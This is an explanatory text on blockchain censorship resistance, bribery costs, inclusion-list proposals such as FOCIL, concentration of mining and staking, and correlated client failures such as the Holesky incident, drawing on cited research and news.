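*Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (Fox, Pai and Resnick, 2023) measures a chain's resistance to censorship by the least a briber must pay to keep a transaction out for a given time. This amount depends on the tip, the part of the fee that goes to the block's producer. If Dana offers a tip of t and the block has room for her payment, the producer loses t by leaving it out, so a bribe of t is enough. Keeping her out of k consecutive blocks with different producers costs kt, while Dana pays her tip only once. In a full block the bribe can be smaller, because the producer recovers part of the loss from the tip on the transaction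 that replaces hers.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026), in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, found that the median tip on Ethereum in late 2025 was about one euro cent. They estimate that a briber could exclude a transaction with that tip for ten cents per block: one cent to replace the tip, one to make the offer attractive, and eight to run the contract that pays the bribe. Excluding it for a whole day would cost €720, or about €7,800 if the sender raised the tip to €1.

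These figures assume that every block producer accepts the bribe. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite an estimate that at most 1.55% of validators are altruistic enough to refuse. At that rate, a validator refuses the bribe after about 65 blocks on average, or 13 minutes. Most payments, though not all, can wait that long.

### When delay is theft

Many contracts pay one person if she acts before a deadline and another if she does not. Suppose Dana and Omar are swapping coins held on two blockchains. Omar locks up $10,000, which Dana can claim by publishing a secret number within an hour. After the hour, he can take back any unclaimed money. Once she publishes the number, Omar can use it to collect her coins on the other chain. If he also keeps her claim out of the ledger until the hour is up, he can get both her coins and his $10,000.

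Ethereum produces 300 blocks an hour. If Dana tips $0.10, Omar could censor her for that hour for $30, leaving aside the cost of the bribery contract. To make the theft unprofitable, her tip must exceed $10,000/300, or about $33. With a deadline of five minutes, or 25 blocks, it must exceed $400.

On a proof-of-work chain, Omar may need to pay only one miner. He can attach a large fee to the transaction that returns his money after the deadline. Miners can collect that fee only if Dana's claim stays out of the chain until then. Suppose Dana tips $1 and Omar offers $200. A miner with 1% of the hashpower has a 1% chance of finding the first block after the deadline, so waiting is worth an expected $2 if the others wait too. A miner with 0.1% expects only 20 cents, so it does better by including Dana's claim for $1. To persuade that miner, Omar would have to offer more than $1,000, which is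 still far less than he would steal. Small miners make this bribe more expensive, whereas in Newman's model they made a majority attack cheaper.

Winzer and co-authors studied temporary censorship of this kind in 2019. MAD-HTLC, a later contract design, requires Omar to reveal his own secret to recover his money. If Dana has already published hers, a miner who sees both secrets can take the money, so Omar gains nothing by delaying her. But a miner could offer Omar a share in return for his secret. He-HTLC, a successor, therefore destroys part of the money instead of giving it all to the miner.

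Auctions have the same weakness. In a model by Fox and colleagues, Dana and Omar bid for an item in a single block. Each values it at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the higher bidder pays the other's bid. Bids are sealed but tips are public, and only Omar can bribe the proposer. Dana does best by tipping the proposer half of what the item is worth to her, so if she values it at $80, she tips $40. If Omar values it at $50, he pays the proposer $40 to drop her bid, then wins the item and pays the seller nothing. Without the bribe, Dana would have won and paid the seller $50. Omar wins three auctions out of four on average, and the seller earns nothing.

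More honest bidders make the problem worse. Omar has to buy out all of them to get the item free, so each bidder's tip also protects the others. Each bidder would therefore rather let someone else pay. By the model's formulas, their combined tips average $25 with one honest bidder, about $12 with two and about $2 with ten. With ten, Omar wins about 98% of the time. Holding the auction over several blocks solves this only if the number of blocks grows faster than the number of bidders.

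Optimistic rollups also rely on a deadline, usually a week, for challenges to a false result to reach the main chain. At ten cents per block, bribing validators to exclude every challenge for that week would cost about €5,000. But if 1.55% of validators refuse bribes, they would produce about 780 of the week's 50,400 blocks, and a watcher could also raise the tip. The long wait therefore protects well against bribery but slows withdrawals. Fox and colleagues note that better censorship resistance would allow a shorter wait.

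### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' coins to hide where they came from. Some of the companies that build and relay Ethereum blocks then began filtering out transactions involving the listed addresses. They had legal reasons to comply, so no bribe was needed.

In *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023), Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues found that relays promising to follow the sanctions initially handled more than 80% of the blocks sold through relays. Yet sanctioned transactions still reached the ledger, because each needed only one block producer willing to include it. If 80% of all producers exclude a payment, it waits five blocks on average, or one minute instead of 12 seconds, and the chance that it waits more than five minutes is below 0.4%. The average wait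 rises to two minutes if 90% exclude it and to 20 minutes if 99% do. The survey *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) also concluded that the sanctions delayed transactions without excluding them. A permanent freeze would require rejecting other producers' blocks, which the companies did not try to do.

The filters were also imperfect. When OFAC listed more addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost, took two days to update its relay's list. Heimbach and colleagues found that every relay whose operator had promised to comply let some sanctioned transactions through.

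OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, withdrawals and new users on three blockchains through June of that year. Use fell sharply after the sanctions, with the pools for large deposits emptying first, and did not recover after the delisting. A rule forcing builders to include transactions would not have prevented this decline, because it would apply only to transactions that people had sent.

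Omitted transactions are still common on Ethereum, though most have no known connection with sanctions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein examined 214,600 blocks from September 2025. For each, they used archived public transactions to reconstruct the block a builder would have produced by taking the highest tips. They then counted the transactions in it that the real block had left out, ignoring any that had been public for less than three seconds. The average was 8.3 per block, and 87% of the omitted transactions could still have gone into the next block. They call all of these censored, but the count does not show why a builder left a transaction out. For example, it may have conflicted with a more profitable private trade.

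On BNB Smart Chain, it may be harder to find a block producer willing to include a censored transaction. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders can bid to build blocks, so they can filter transactions before any validator sees the block. Validators require a minimum fee from the public but sometimes use private inclusion lists to insert their own transactions for a third of that fee. Inclusion lists can therefore also benefit insiders, depending on who writes them.

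### How FOCIL works

The leading proposal for Ethereum is called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL, and its formal number is EIP-7805. It gives the job of listing transactions to a different group of validators in each slot:

1. The protocol selects a committee of 16 validators.
2. Each member looks at the public transactions waiting on its own machine and broadcasts a list of those it wants included.
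3. The builder of the next block must include every transaction on any of the lists, provided that it is valid and the block has room.
4. Validators compare the block with the lists they received and vote only for a block that honours them.

If Dana's payment appears on even one list, a builder who omits it risks losing the block and all the income from it. The protocol does not have to establish the builder's reason. Paying the builder to omit the payment would then count as a bribe rather than a fee.

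Under FOCIL, the briber must bribe all 16 members as well as the builder to censor Dana. Spiesberger and Hartenstein put the cost at no more than €1.54 per block for a payment with a median tip. This works out to about nine cents for each member, nearly all of it for running the contract, plus ten cents for the builder. Members are not paid for the transactions they list, so they lose nothing by leaving one out. The builder can be punished for omitting a listed transaction, but only if an unpaid member lists it first.

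Even a few validators who refuse bribes would help. If 1.55% of validators refused, a committee of 16 would have a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The briber would then fail after four or five blocks on average, or about 54 seconds, instead of 13 minutes, and would have about an 8% chance of censoring Dana for ten blocks in a row.

The estimate of €1.54 also assumes that members will change their behaviour for one cent. With 1.1 million validators, each would serve on a committee about once every ten days, so the owner of a single validator has little reason to install software that accepts such bribes. A company with 100,000 validators could collect about €105 a day if someone bribed every committee, but it would risk its reputation for very little. Spiesberger and Hartenstein acknowledge that one cent matters only to operators of many validators. A realistic bribe would probably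 have to be larger, but an attacker with $10,000 at stake could afford much more.

### Ways around the lists

An attacker could bypass the committee and bribe the validators who vote on the block. Spiesberger and Hartenstein assume that bribing a majority of the roughly 30,000 voters would cost more than a block earns. An estimate by Soóki-Tóth and colleagues supports that assumption. They found that the bribery contract PayToAttest could buy about half of a voting committee for up to $334, while the median block in late 2025 earned its producer about €28 in tips. But a cost of $334 gives little protection to an auction or a contract worth thousands.

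Bribing a producer to publish no block is cheaper. Slightly more than €28 would compensate the producer of a median block, whatever the inclusion lists required, which limits how much any such list can add to the cost of censorship. An hour of empty slots would cost about €8,500 if every producer accepted, but it would also halt all other payments, and everyone would notice.

A builder can also exploit the exception for full blocks by filling the block with its own transactions. At late-2025 prices, this would have cost about €35 in the median block. The builder pays this through the base fee, a compulsory charge that the protocol destroys and that rises by 12.5% after each full block. Filling blocks for two minutes would therefore cost about €630, and ten minutes would cost about €100,000, so the method suits attacks on short deadlines rather than prolonged censorship.

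In the median block, about 44% of transactions had never appeared in public beforehand, so an independent committee member could not have listed them. FOCIL also does not require a listed transaction to have a particular position in the block, so Sven can still place his trades around Dana's purchase. She may then be worse off than if the builder had excluded her purchase.

### Several proposers at once

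Another approach is to let several proposers each publish part of the same block. Dana's payment goes through if any of them includes it, and each proposer that includes it can earn a tip. At the median tip of one cent, this incentive adds little to the cost of censorship. Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimate that with 16 proposers, censorship would cost €1.60 per block, only six cents more than under FOCIL.

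Fox and colleagues propose a tip that depends on how many proposers include the transaction. Suppose Dana offers each proposer who includes her payment 10 cents if others include it too, but $50 if no one else does. If all 16 proposers include it, she pays $1.60. A briber who wants all 16 to leave it out must offer each of them $50, because each could earn that much by being the only one to include it. Censorship then costs $800, or 500 times what Dana pays.

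This defence uses Buterin's P + epsilon attack, since Dana never has to pay the $50 if the promise works. In the auction model, two simultaneous proposers are enough to make Omar abandon bribery and bid normally.

The defence depends on the proposers being independent. If one company controlled all 16 positions, it could include Dana's payment once and collect the $50, so a briber would need to offer it only slightly more than $50 to leave the payment out. Fox and colleagues note that a few proposers produce most blocks on the major chains. They add that several proposers may include the same transaction, which wastes space, and that the protocol needs a new rule for ordering transactions from different proposers. Attackers could also flood the chain with transactions through any proposer.

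### Making builders disclose omissions

In FairFIL, Spiesberger and Hartenstein's own design, each builder must publish with its block a list of every public transaction that it could have included but left out. Validators check the list against the transactions they have seen and reject the block if a majority find the list incomplete. The next builder must include everything on the list or lose its own block.

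A briber can still buy the first omission for ten cents. To extend it to a second block, the briber must get one of the two blocks rejected, and so must pay the builder the whole block's income. The table compares this design with the others, using a payment with a median tip. AUCIL, another committee design, assigns transactions to 32 members, who can earn tips, and it rewards whoever combines the most lists.

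| Design | One block | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum without lists | €0.10 | €1 |
| FOCIL | Up to €1.54 | Up to €15.40 |
| 16 simultaneous proposers, ordinary tips | Up to €1.60 | Up to €16 |
| AUCIL | Up to €3.30 | Up to €33 |
| FairFIL | €0.10 | €141 |

FairFIL is designed to make censorship a provable offence. The proof is that a majority of validators agree on what they saw, so it works only if they saw nearly the same transactions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein compared four monitoring nodes in the United States and Germany. In 96% of blocks, all four had seen every required transaction in time, and in every block at least two had. Four nodes provide little evidence about a network of over a million validators, and the measurements cover only ordinary traffic. An attacker might send a transaction to only half the network just before the cutoff, hoping to get an honest builder's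 block rejected.

### Encrypted transactions

Transactions could also stay encrypted until the builder has committed to including them. Sven could not place trades around Dana's purchase if he could not read it, and a builder could not search it for a sanctioned address.

Encrypting bids protects them less than it seems to if the tips remain visible. In the two-person auction, Dana tips half her value, so anyone who sees a $40 tip can infer that her sealed bid is $80. Omar can decide whether to buy out her bid from the tip alone, without inferring the amount of the bid. In the model, conditional tips with several proposers would remove this clue, because every honest bidder offers the same tips whatever the item is worth to her.

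The tips could be encrypted too, with a group of validators jointly computing which transactions pay the most. Fox and colleagues point out that the proposer could still ignore the result unless the chain's rules invalidated any block that didn't follow it. Encryption therefore needs a rule that forces inclusion, because without one, a builder who cannot tell which encrypted transaction is Dana's could leave out all of them.

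### FOCIL's uncertain future

In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's protocol team rated FOCIL one of two "must-ship" features for Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). On a developers' call on 26 November, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, a co-founder of the research group Ethlabs, argued for dropping it to focus on protection against quantum computers, which may one day be able to forge signatures. The Block reported that the developers disagreed and put off the decision. FOCIL was still the upgrade's main feature after the call.

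On 4 December, Basis Desk reported that developers had agreed during a later call to remove FOCIL, after its proponents withdrew their support. The site says the article is AI-generated and labels the change "proposed", so the removal looks likely but needs confirmation from the developers' own records.

Ethlabs wanted Ethereum ready for quantum computers by 2027 instead of 2029, because AI might shorten the time left to replace vulnerable cryptography. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the US government had referred to these findings in an announcement on 2 December. The statement does not mention Ethereum, and Ethlabs made its case before that announcement.

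If developers drop FOCIL from Hegotá, a payment that the leading builders exclude will still have to wait for a proposer who uses another builder or assembles the block herself.

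## Concentration of hashpower and stake

Most of the defences described so far need enforcers who decide independently. Ethereum has about 1.1 million validators, but each is only a signing key with a deposit, and one company can run 100,000 of them. A few pools direct most of Bitcoin's mining machines. Whether there are too many enforcers to buy or coordinate therefore depends on how many people direct the validators and machines.

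### Why miners join pools

Suppose Hana owns enough machines to find an average of one Bitcoin block a year, and each block is worth $250,000. Blocks arrive at random, so the number she finds follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation of her annual income is therefore $250,000, the same as her average income. She has a 37% chance of finding nothing all year, and she would still have to pay for electricity.

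Now suppose she joins a pool with 10% of the hashpower. The pool finds about 5,256 blocks a year, with a standard deviation of about 72. Hana does 1/5,256 of the pool's work and receives that fraction of the rewards. Her average income is still $250,000 before the pool's fee, but its standard deviation falls to about $3,450, or 1.4%. Even a 2% fee, which would cost her $5,000 a year, is a small price for avoiding a one-in-three chance of earning nothing.

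A pool with 1% of the hashpower would reduce the deviation to 4.4%, and one with 30% would reduce it to 0.8%. Steadier income therefore explains why pools exist, but hardly why one would grow to a third of the hashpower. Pools that pay a fixed sum for each near miss have a further reason to grow, because their operators bear the remaining risk and a large operator needs a smaller reserve relative to its income.

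A mining pool's operator chooses the transactions in each block and the earlier block to build on. The operator cannot take the members' machines, and members can leave by changing a setting, but they have to notice a problem first. The cheapest majority attack in Budish's example takes only 2 hours and 20 minutes. The instructions a pool usually sends its members show which block it is extending but include only hashes of the transactions, so a member can detect a secret branch more easily than an omitted payment.

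### Cheap electricity and large sites

Ownership of the machines is also concentrated. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, explain this with a model in which miners share a fixed reward in proportion to their hashpower. Set the reward to 1, and let Q be the total hashpower and x one miner's share. Another unit of hashpower earns 1/Q but also lowers the income of the miner's other machines, so the net gain is (1 − x)/Q. The miner keeps buying until this gain equals the cost c of a unit, which gives

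x = 1 − cQ.

Suppose ten miners with equal costs each have 10% of the hashpower. If one of them cuts its costs by 20%, its share rises to 26.5%, and the other nine fall to 8.2% each. A miner whose costs are 20% below those of another active miner has at least 20% of the hashpower, however many rivals it has. Several small cost disadvantages can also keep a miner out of the market. This happens if three rivals have costs 20% lower and five have costs 10% lower, because those percentages add up to more than 100.

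Larger miners may also get more from each dollar, since they buy machines in bulk, cool them more cheaply and lose fewer blocks when two miners find one at about the same time. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by making rewards proportional to investment raised to a power α greater than 1. Every active miner then has a share of at least 1 − 1/α, so there can be at most α/(α − 1) of them. With α at 1.1, doubling the investment gives about 2.14 times the mining power, and there can be at most 11 active miners.

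Concentration also makes a majority attack slightly cheaper. Budish's estimate assumed miners spend the whole reward on mining. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model without scale economies, n equal miners together spend only (n − 1)/n of it, because each holds back to protect its own income. Ten miners would together spend $225,000 per block instead of $250,000.

In the model, each miner can expand without limit at a constant unit cost. Supplies of cheap electricity are limited, so the miner with the lowest costs probably cannot grow as large as the formula predicts.

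### Why stake gathers with a few providers

Arnosti and Weinberg suggested that proof of stake might lead to less concentration than proof of work, because the price of a coin varies less between buyers than the price of electricity. Stake has still become concentrated among large providers, for other reasons.

Running an Ethereum validator requires 32 ether (about $86,000 at $2,700 per ether), suitable hardware, and the skill to maintain it. A solo staker discussing *EIP-8363* on the Ethereum Magicians forum called these the biggest barriers. An exchange already holds its customers' coins and can stake small amounts for them.

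In liquid staking, a depositor gives ether to a provider such as Lido and receives a token that represents a claim on it. The ether stays locked, but the depositor can sell the token or use it as collateral for a loan. Traders and lenders prefer a token that many others accept, so the largest provider attracts new deposits more easily.

pintail, de Tychey and colleagues (2026), in *EIP-8363*, a proposal to reduce staking rewards, add two reasons. The first is tax. If people staked all existing ether, validators would earn about 1.5% a year while the supply also grew by 1.5%. A solo staker who paid 40% income tax on the reward would keep 0.9% and own a shrinking share of the supply. Some funds and staking tokens shield their holders from this tax.

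Depositors may also expect to be rescued from slashing. If slashing threatened a large share of all ether, the owners of that ether would have the motive and resources to organize a hard fork that reversed the penalties. Depositors who count on this have less reason to avoid a dominant provider, so the provider grows further.

### How many parties make a majority

A common measure of concentration, often called the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of parties whose combined share passes a threshold. Adding shares from largest to smallest until the total passes the threshold gives this number. The largest share alone gives a lower bound on it.

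In March 2026 Bitcoin's largest pool, Foundry USA, had roughly 30% to 33% of the hashpower, so a majority required at least two pools. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put Lido's share of Ethereum's stake at 23.9% in 2025. Lido and one or more other providers with a combined 9.5% would have held more than a third of the stake, enough to halt finality. No two providers could have reached half, since twice Lido's share is 47.8%.

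| Parties counted | Threshold | Smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin pools, 2018 | Half | At most 4 |
| Owners of Bitcoin machines, 2017 | Half | At most 11 |
| Bitcoin pools, March 2026 | Half | At least 2 |
| Ethereum staking providers, 2025 | One third | At least 2 |
| Ethereum staking providers, 2025 | Half or two thirds | At least 3 |
| Zcash pools, September 2023 | Half | 1 |

The number of parties needed for a majority depends heavily on who counts as one party. Suppose the three largest pools have 30%, 15% and 12% of the hashpower. A majority needs all three. If the second pool also supplies block templates, the draft blocks that members work on, to smaller pools with another 6%, two parties are enough. But if each owner of mining machines counts as a party and none has more than 2% of the hashpower, a majority needs at least 26 owners.

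Some Bitcoin pools appear to share templates. In *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, the pseudonymous researcher b10c found that AntPool, Braiins, Poolin, Binance Pool and Ultimus issued instructions with the same peculiarities. But counting these five as one party may go too far. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026), b10c reported that when SpiderPool published two competing blocks in August 2026, the five did not all build on the same block. Some of them may get their templates from different nodes.

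Ethereum has a similar ambiguity because Lido assigns its depositors' ether to separate companies that run the validators and hold the signing keys. A briber who wants conflicting votes would have to approach these companies, while someone who wants to change which companies receive the ether would go to Lido.

Pool operators can censor payments or start a secret branch at once, but they can continue only while the machines' owners stay in the pool. The number of operators therefore matters more for an attack that takes two hours, and the number of owners matters more for one that takes a month.

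### One pool with half of Zcash

In September 2023 the mining pool ViaBTC had more than 51% of the hashpower of the privacy currency Zcash, according to Blockworks' *Mining pool ViaBTC controls over 51% of Zcash hash rate*. The next largest pool had about 18%. The exchange Coinbase warned of double-spends and censorship, and began requiring 110 blocks before accepting a deposit, which lengthened the wait from about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

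No waiting period can fully protect against a majority of hashpower, but a longer one makes an attack easier to notice. If ViaBTC had moved its machines to a secret branch, the public branch would have lost half its hashpower. The public branch would have slowed only briefly, because Zcash adjusts its mining difficulty after every block. Pool members would still have had more than two hours to notice the change and leave the pool.

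Zooko Wilcox, who led the company behind Zcash, shared an appeal for people to persuade miners to switch pools. He also told journalists that his company was the wrong one to ask, because Zcash was a decentralized protocol. Nobody could order the miners to switch, and each miner would have had to take the trouble to do so for the benefit of all users.

### Foundry's seven blocks

On 23 March 2026 Foundry mined seven Bitcoin blocks in a row, displacing one block by AntPool and one by ViaBTC. Most nodes had received only the AntPool and ViaBTC blocks until Foundry found a third block on its own branch. They then switched to Foundry's branch because it was longer. The sequence looked like selfish mining.

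In *Two block reorg at height 941880* (2026), b10c argued that the reorg was an accident. One of Foundry's members shared the instructions it had received from the pool that day. Foundry had told its members to build on AntPool's block, then switched them to its own competing block about a second later. It did the same when ViaBTC's block arrived. A pool that was secretly building a lead would have had no reason to work on its rivals' blocks first.

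The blocks stayed hidden because Bitcoin's standard software does not announce a block that ties with one it already has. When b10c recreated the sequence on four test nodes, Foundry's tied blocks reached only the neighboring node. The motive was also weak, since the two blocks contained only 0.025 bitcoins in fees, according to the news site U.Today.

One participant, Zawy12, disagreed, arguing that a pool could delay its instructions on purpose and call it an accident. But Zawy12 accepted that Foundry, with 33% of the hashpower and little help from other miners, could not expect to profit. This matches the worst-case threshold of one third for selfish mining. The evidence makes deliberate withholding unlikely, though much of it depends on one member's willingness to share data.

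Foundry departed from the usual practice of building on the block seen first by preferring its own block in a tie. This is sensible, because it earns two rewards instead of one if it also finds the next block. But a pool with a third of the hashpower wins a tie at least a third of the time, while a pool with 1% may win only one in a hundred. Large pools therefore lose a smaller share of their blocks, which is one of the scale advantages in Arnosti and Weinberg's model.

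The run of seven blocks is weak evidence, because a pool with 30% of the hashpower should have about eight runs of seven or more each year. *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts* (sorukumar, 2026) initially reported that Foundry had over three times as many as expected, but that calculation used an average share of 24%, which included years when Foundry was smaller. With a share of about 30%, the excess shrank to 19%, which chance could explain.

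In a post copied by Money Penny (2026), Jason Hughes of the pool OCEAN warned that a real attack would look the same as this event until it succeeded, though he did not call the event itself an attack. He also claimed that Foundry had a very high chance of replacing a few blocks if it tried. Nakamoto's formula gives a pool with 33% of the hashpower about a 12% chance of overtaking two public blocks if it starts after they have appeared. A single attempt would therefore probably fail, but a pool that kept trying would soon succeed.

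### Hijacked connections

In November 2026 an attacker obtained Bitcoin hashpower without paying its owners. Internet providers tell each other which addresses they can reach, and routers use the most specific route available. According to UA.News' *Capacity of more than a thousand bitcoin miners redirected to fake pool*, a pool's provider had announced a route to a block of 4,096 addresses. The attacker announced a route to 256 of them, including the pool's, so the miners' traffic went to the attacker's server.

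Many miners still use Stratum V1, a protocol whose basic version does not let them verify the identity of the server they connect to. In one attack, a fake server accepted every password, copied instructions from a large pool and submitted the miners' work under its own name. The miners' machines appeared to work normally while the attacker collected the rewards.

The Block's *Bitcoin miners hit by hashrate hijacking attack exploiting unencrypted connections* (2026) reported that the hijacked hashpower grew more than tenfold in two weeks. It peaked at only about 0.18% of Bitcoin's total, and CoinDesk estimated the attacker's possible income at under $17,000. Braiins, the pool that uncovered the hijacking, thought the attacker was "testing the waters". A similar theft in 2014 brought in about $83,000 over four months.

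Redirecting a majority would have taken over 270 times as much hashpower. But the attacker could have sent the machines work for a secret branch instead, whether or not their owners were honest. Pools make such an attack easier, because thousands of machines connect to a few known addresses.

### What large operators have to lose

Newman showed that spreading mining among more owners can make a majority cheaper to bribe, so concentration can offer some protection. A large operator also has customers who can leave if it takes bribes. But its own income may be small compared with the hashpower or stake it directs. At $250,000 per block, a pool with 30% of Bitcoin's hashpower handles about $3.9 billion of rewards a year. If it keeps 1%, the operator earns $39 million, far less than the $1 billion theft in Budish's example.

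A few companies can also agree on a plan by phone, without the anonymous accounts and large deposits used in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme. Governments can easily locate these companies, and some builders and relays obeyed the Tornado Cash sanctions without being bribed. A participant in the *EIP-8363* discussion argued that a successful attack on Ethereum would probably come through stolen keys, compromised custodians or government coercion rather than purchased stake. Exchanges can vote with their customers' coins, as some did on the blockchain Steem in 2020.

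Large operators are probably harder to corrupt with small anonymous bribes, but more exposed to intruders and to official orders to censor, which slashing does not deter.

### Letting members build their own blocks

Pool members could choose the transactions themselves and use the pool only to share rewards. OCEAN offers this through a system called DATUM, in which members run their own nodes. Hughes, who was promoting his own pool's product, argues that censorship by the pool would then be practically impossible, even if every miner belonged to it. An operator could still refuse to pay for blocks it disliked, but members would see the refusal.

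Stratum V2, a newer protocol, also lets members choose transactions. Braiins' *Hashrate robbery* predicts that this feature will persuade few miners to adopt it soon. A member who builds her own blocks has to run a node, while the benefit goes to everyone who uses Bitcoin, so most members would rather leave the work to others. The protocol's encryption protects a miner's own income from hijackers, so the November thefts may do more to spread it than concern about censorship has.

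### The proposal to burn staking rewards

EIP-8363, published in August 2026, tried to stop stake from accumulating by reducing the reward for it. If D is the amount of ether staked, the protocol would destroy a fraction

(D / 60.25 million)^(3/2)

of the rewards. The fraction would reach 100% when about half of all ether was staked. The table leaves out income from fees and extractable value.

| Ether staked | Yearly yield now | Share burned | Yield after the burn |
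|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million, about the present level | 2.6% | 54% | 1.2% |
| 50 million | 2.3% | 76% | 0.6% |
| 60.25 million | 2.1% | 100% | 0% |

The reduction would take 18 months to phase in. Large operators would be the first to lose by growing, because additional stake would lower the yield on all their existing stake. pintail and colleagues calculate that an operator with half the stake would start to lose by growing once 31% of all ether was staked. For an operator with Lido's 2025 share, the same formula gives about 40%. About a third of all ether is staked now, so Lido would still gain by growing.

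The burn could also drive out small validators. Staking 32 ether now earns about 0.84 ether a year, or $2,260. After the burn it would earn about $1,040, and a solo staker who spent $500 a year on equipment would use up almost half of that income. A large company can spread its costs over thousands of validators. A defender of the proposal replied to a similar objection that the main purpose was to keep a large reserve of unstaked ether, whose owners could oppose a captured set of validators.

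Other critics objected to the proposal's scope and timing. One forum participant wanted a milder rule that would reduce rewards only near the dangerous level of staking. Another complained that the proposal was published 48 hours before a deadline for the Hegotá upgrade. Some opponents also had a financial interest. In *EIP-8363*, Sawinyh (2026) reported that the founders of two of the largest businesses built on staking yield had campaigned against it.

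The proposal's authors withdrew it from Hegotá in October 2026. De Tychey agreed with critics that upgrade planning was the wrong way to decide how much ether the protocol should issue, according to The Block, but he stood by the warning about capture. The authors planned a separate series of meetings ending in April 2027. Lido, which earns its income from staking, offered to help steer the process.

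## Correlated failure from shared software

Validators with different owners in different countries can fail at the same moment because they run the same program, called a client. An Ethereum validator needs both an execution client, which runs the transactions in each block, and a consensus client, which compares branches and casts votes. Separate teams write competing versions of each. The leading execution clients are Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth, and the leading consensus clients are Lighthouse, Prysm and Teku.

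### One hundred validators and one bug

Suppose 100 validators with equal stakes go through a software upgrade, and each has a 10% chance of failing. On average ten fail, whether or not the failures are correlated. But the chance that enough fail at once to disrupt the network depends almost entirely on how correlated the failures are.

| Arrangement | Chance that over a third fail | Chance that over two thirds fail |
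|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently | 1 in 14 billion | About 1 in 10^42 |
| All 100 share one program | 10% | 10% |
| Four programs with 25 validators each | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Four programs with 60, 20, 10 and 10 | 10.1% | 2.7% |

Splitting 100 validators equally among four programs is much less safe than having them fail independently, but it makes a failure of more than two thirds of them 27 times less likely than if they all ran a single program. If 60 of the 100 run the same program, the other three programs do almost nothing to reduce the chance that more than a third fail. The last two rows also assume that different programs never share a bug.

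### How a faulty client could finalize an invalid chain

If a client used by more than a third of the stake crashes, finality stops until enough validators return. A client that accepts an invalid block can do more damage. Feist (2022), in *Run the majority client at your own peril*, considers a bug that lets someone create ether out of nothing. Branch A contains the invalid block and branch B does not. Correct clients accept only B, while the faulty client accepts both and follows the one with more votes. The result depends on the faulty client's share of the stake:

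- **Less than half.** B gets more votes, so the faulty client's validators switch to it too. The network loses a block or two.
- **Between half and two thirds.** The chain splits, and neither branch can finalize. Once developers fix the client, its validators move to B. Feist expects them to lose less than 1% of their stake.
- **More than two thirds.** The faulty client's validators finalize A, and a software fix no longer lets them return.

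Suppose 70 of 100 validators run the faulty client, and the last checkpoint that both branches share is at height 9. The 70 vote from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 on branch A. These votes finalize the invalid checkpoint at height 10. Developers then repair the client, and the 70 now want to support branch B, where the latest justified checkpoint is still at height 9. A vote from 9 to 12 would surround their earlier vote from 10 to 11, and a vote from 9 to 11 would be a double vote. Either vote is a slashable offence, and with 70% of the stake slashed, each of the 70 would lose its entire stake.

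They therefore have to wait until the other 30 can justify a later checkpoint on B by themselves. The inactivity leak must reduce the 70 units of stake to 15, a loss of 79%, before 30 is two thirds of the total. With the 43.8 million ether staked at the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls*, 2026), the loss would be about 24 million ether. An absent validator's stake falls far enough for the protocol to eject it after about three weeks (*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*), so the wait would last about a month.

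### Holesky

The Holesky test network came close to this in February 2025. Developers and staking companies used it to rehearse Ethereum's upgrades with coins that had no value. On 24 February they activated the Pectra upgrade, which included the Electra changes to slashing. Three of the five execution clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). When someone made a deposit, these clients accepted a block that the other two, Erigon and Reth, correctly rejected.

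Although the three clients came from separate teams, counting them would have overstated their independence. But EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some of them had used the main network's address by mistake, so this particular error would probably have been harmless there.

ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, ran all its Holesky validators with Geth. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid branch within 50 minutes of the upgrade. The share then reached 71%, enough to justify a checkpoint. To prevent finality, ChainSafe shut down its validators about an hour and a half after the upgrade, and a Lighthouse developer had already shut down others. An unrelated bug in Lodestar may have helped by keeping 5% to 6% of the stake offline.

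The shutdown prevented finality, but ChainSafe's validators had already cast votes that conflicted with the valid branch, and they could not switch to it without being slashed. Three days after the upgrade, only about 10% of the stake was on that branch. Even repaired nodes had trouble finding it. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Lighthouse ignored any branch that did not descend from the justified checkpoint. Lighthouse's developers had to add a setting that let operators reject the bad block manually. Nodes also store competing branches until one is final, so Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to over a terabyte.

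Developers then decided to slash validators to speed up the recovery. Validators normally keep a record of their past votes to avoid contradicting them. EthStaker's instructions for operators, *Holesky invalid block* (2025), first told them to keep this protection and then, on 28 February, to remove it. The attempt did not restore finality at once. Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet* reported that participation had reached only 53% and that developers expected to wait until 28 March.

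Finality returned on 10 March, according to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade Attains Finality on Holesky Testnet Overcoming Disruption* (2025). An absent validator loses about a quarter of its stake in two weeks of the inactivity leak. Ignoring slashing, this lowers the share of validators that must vote from 67% to about 60%, so the recovery depended mainly on operators repairing their nodes and coming back online.

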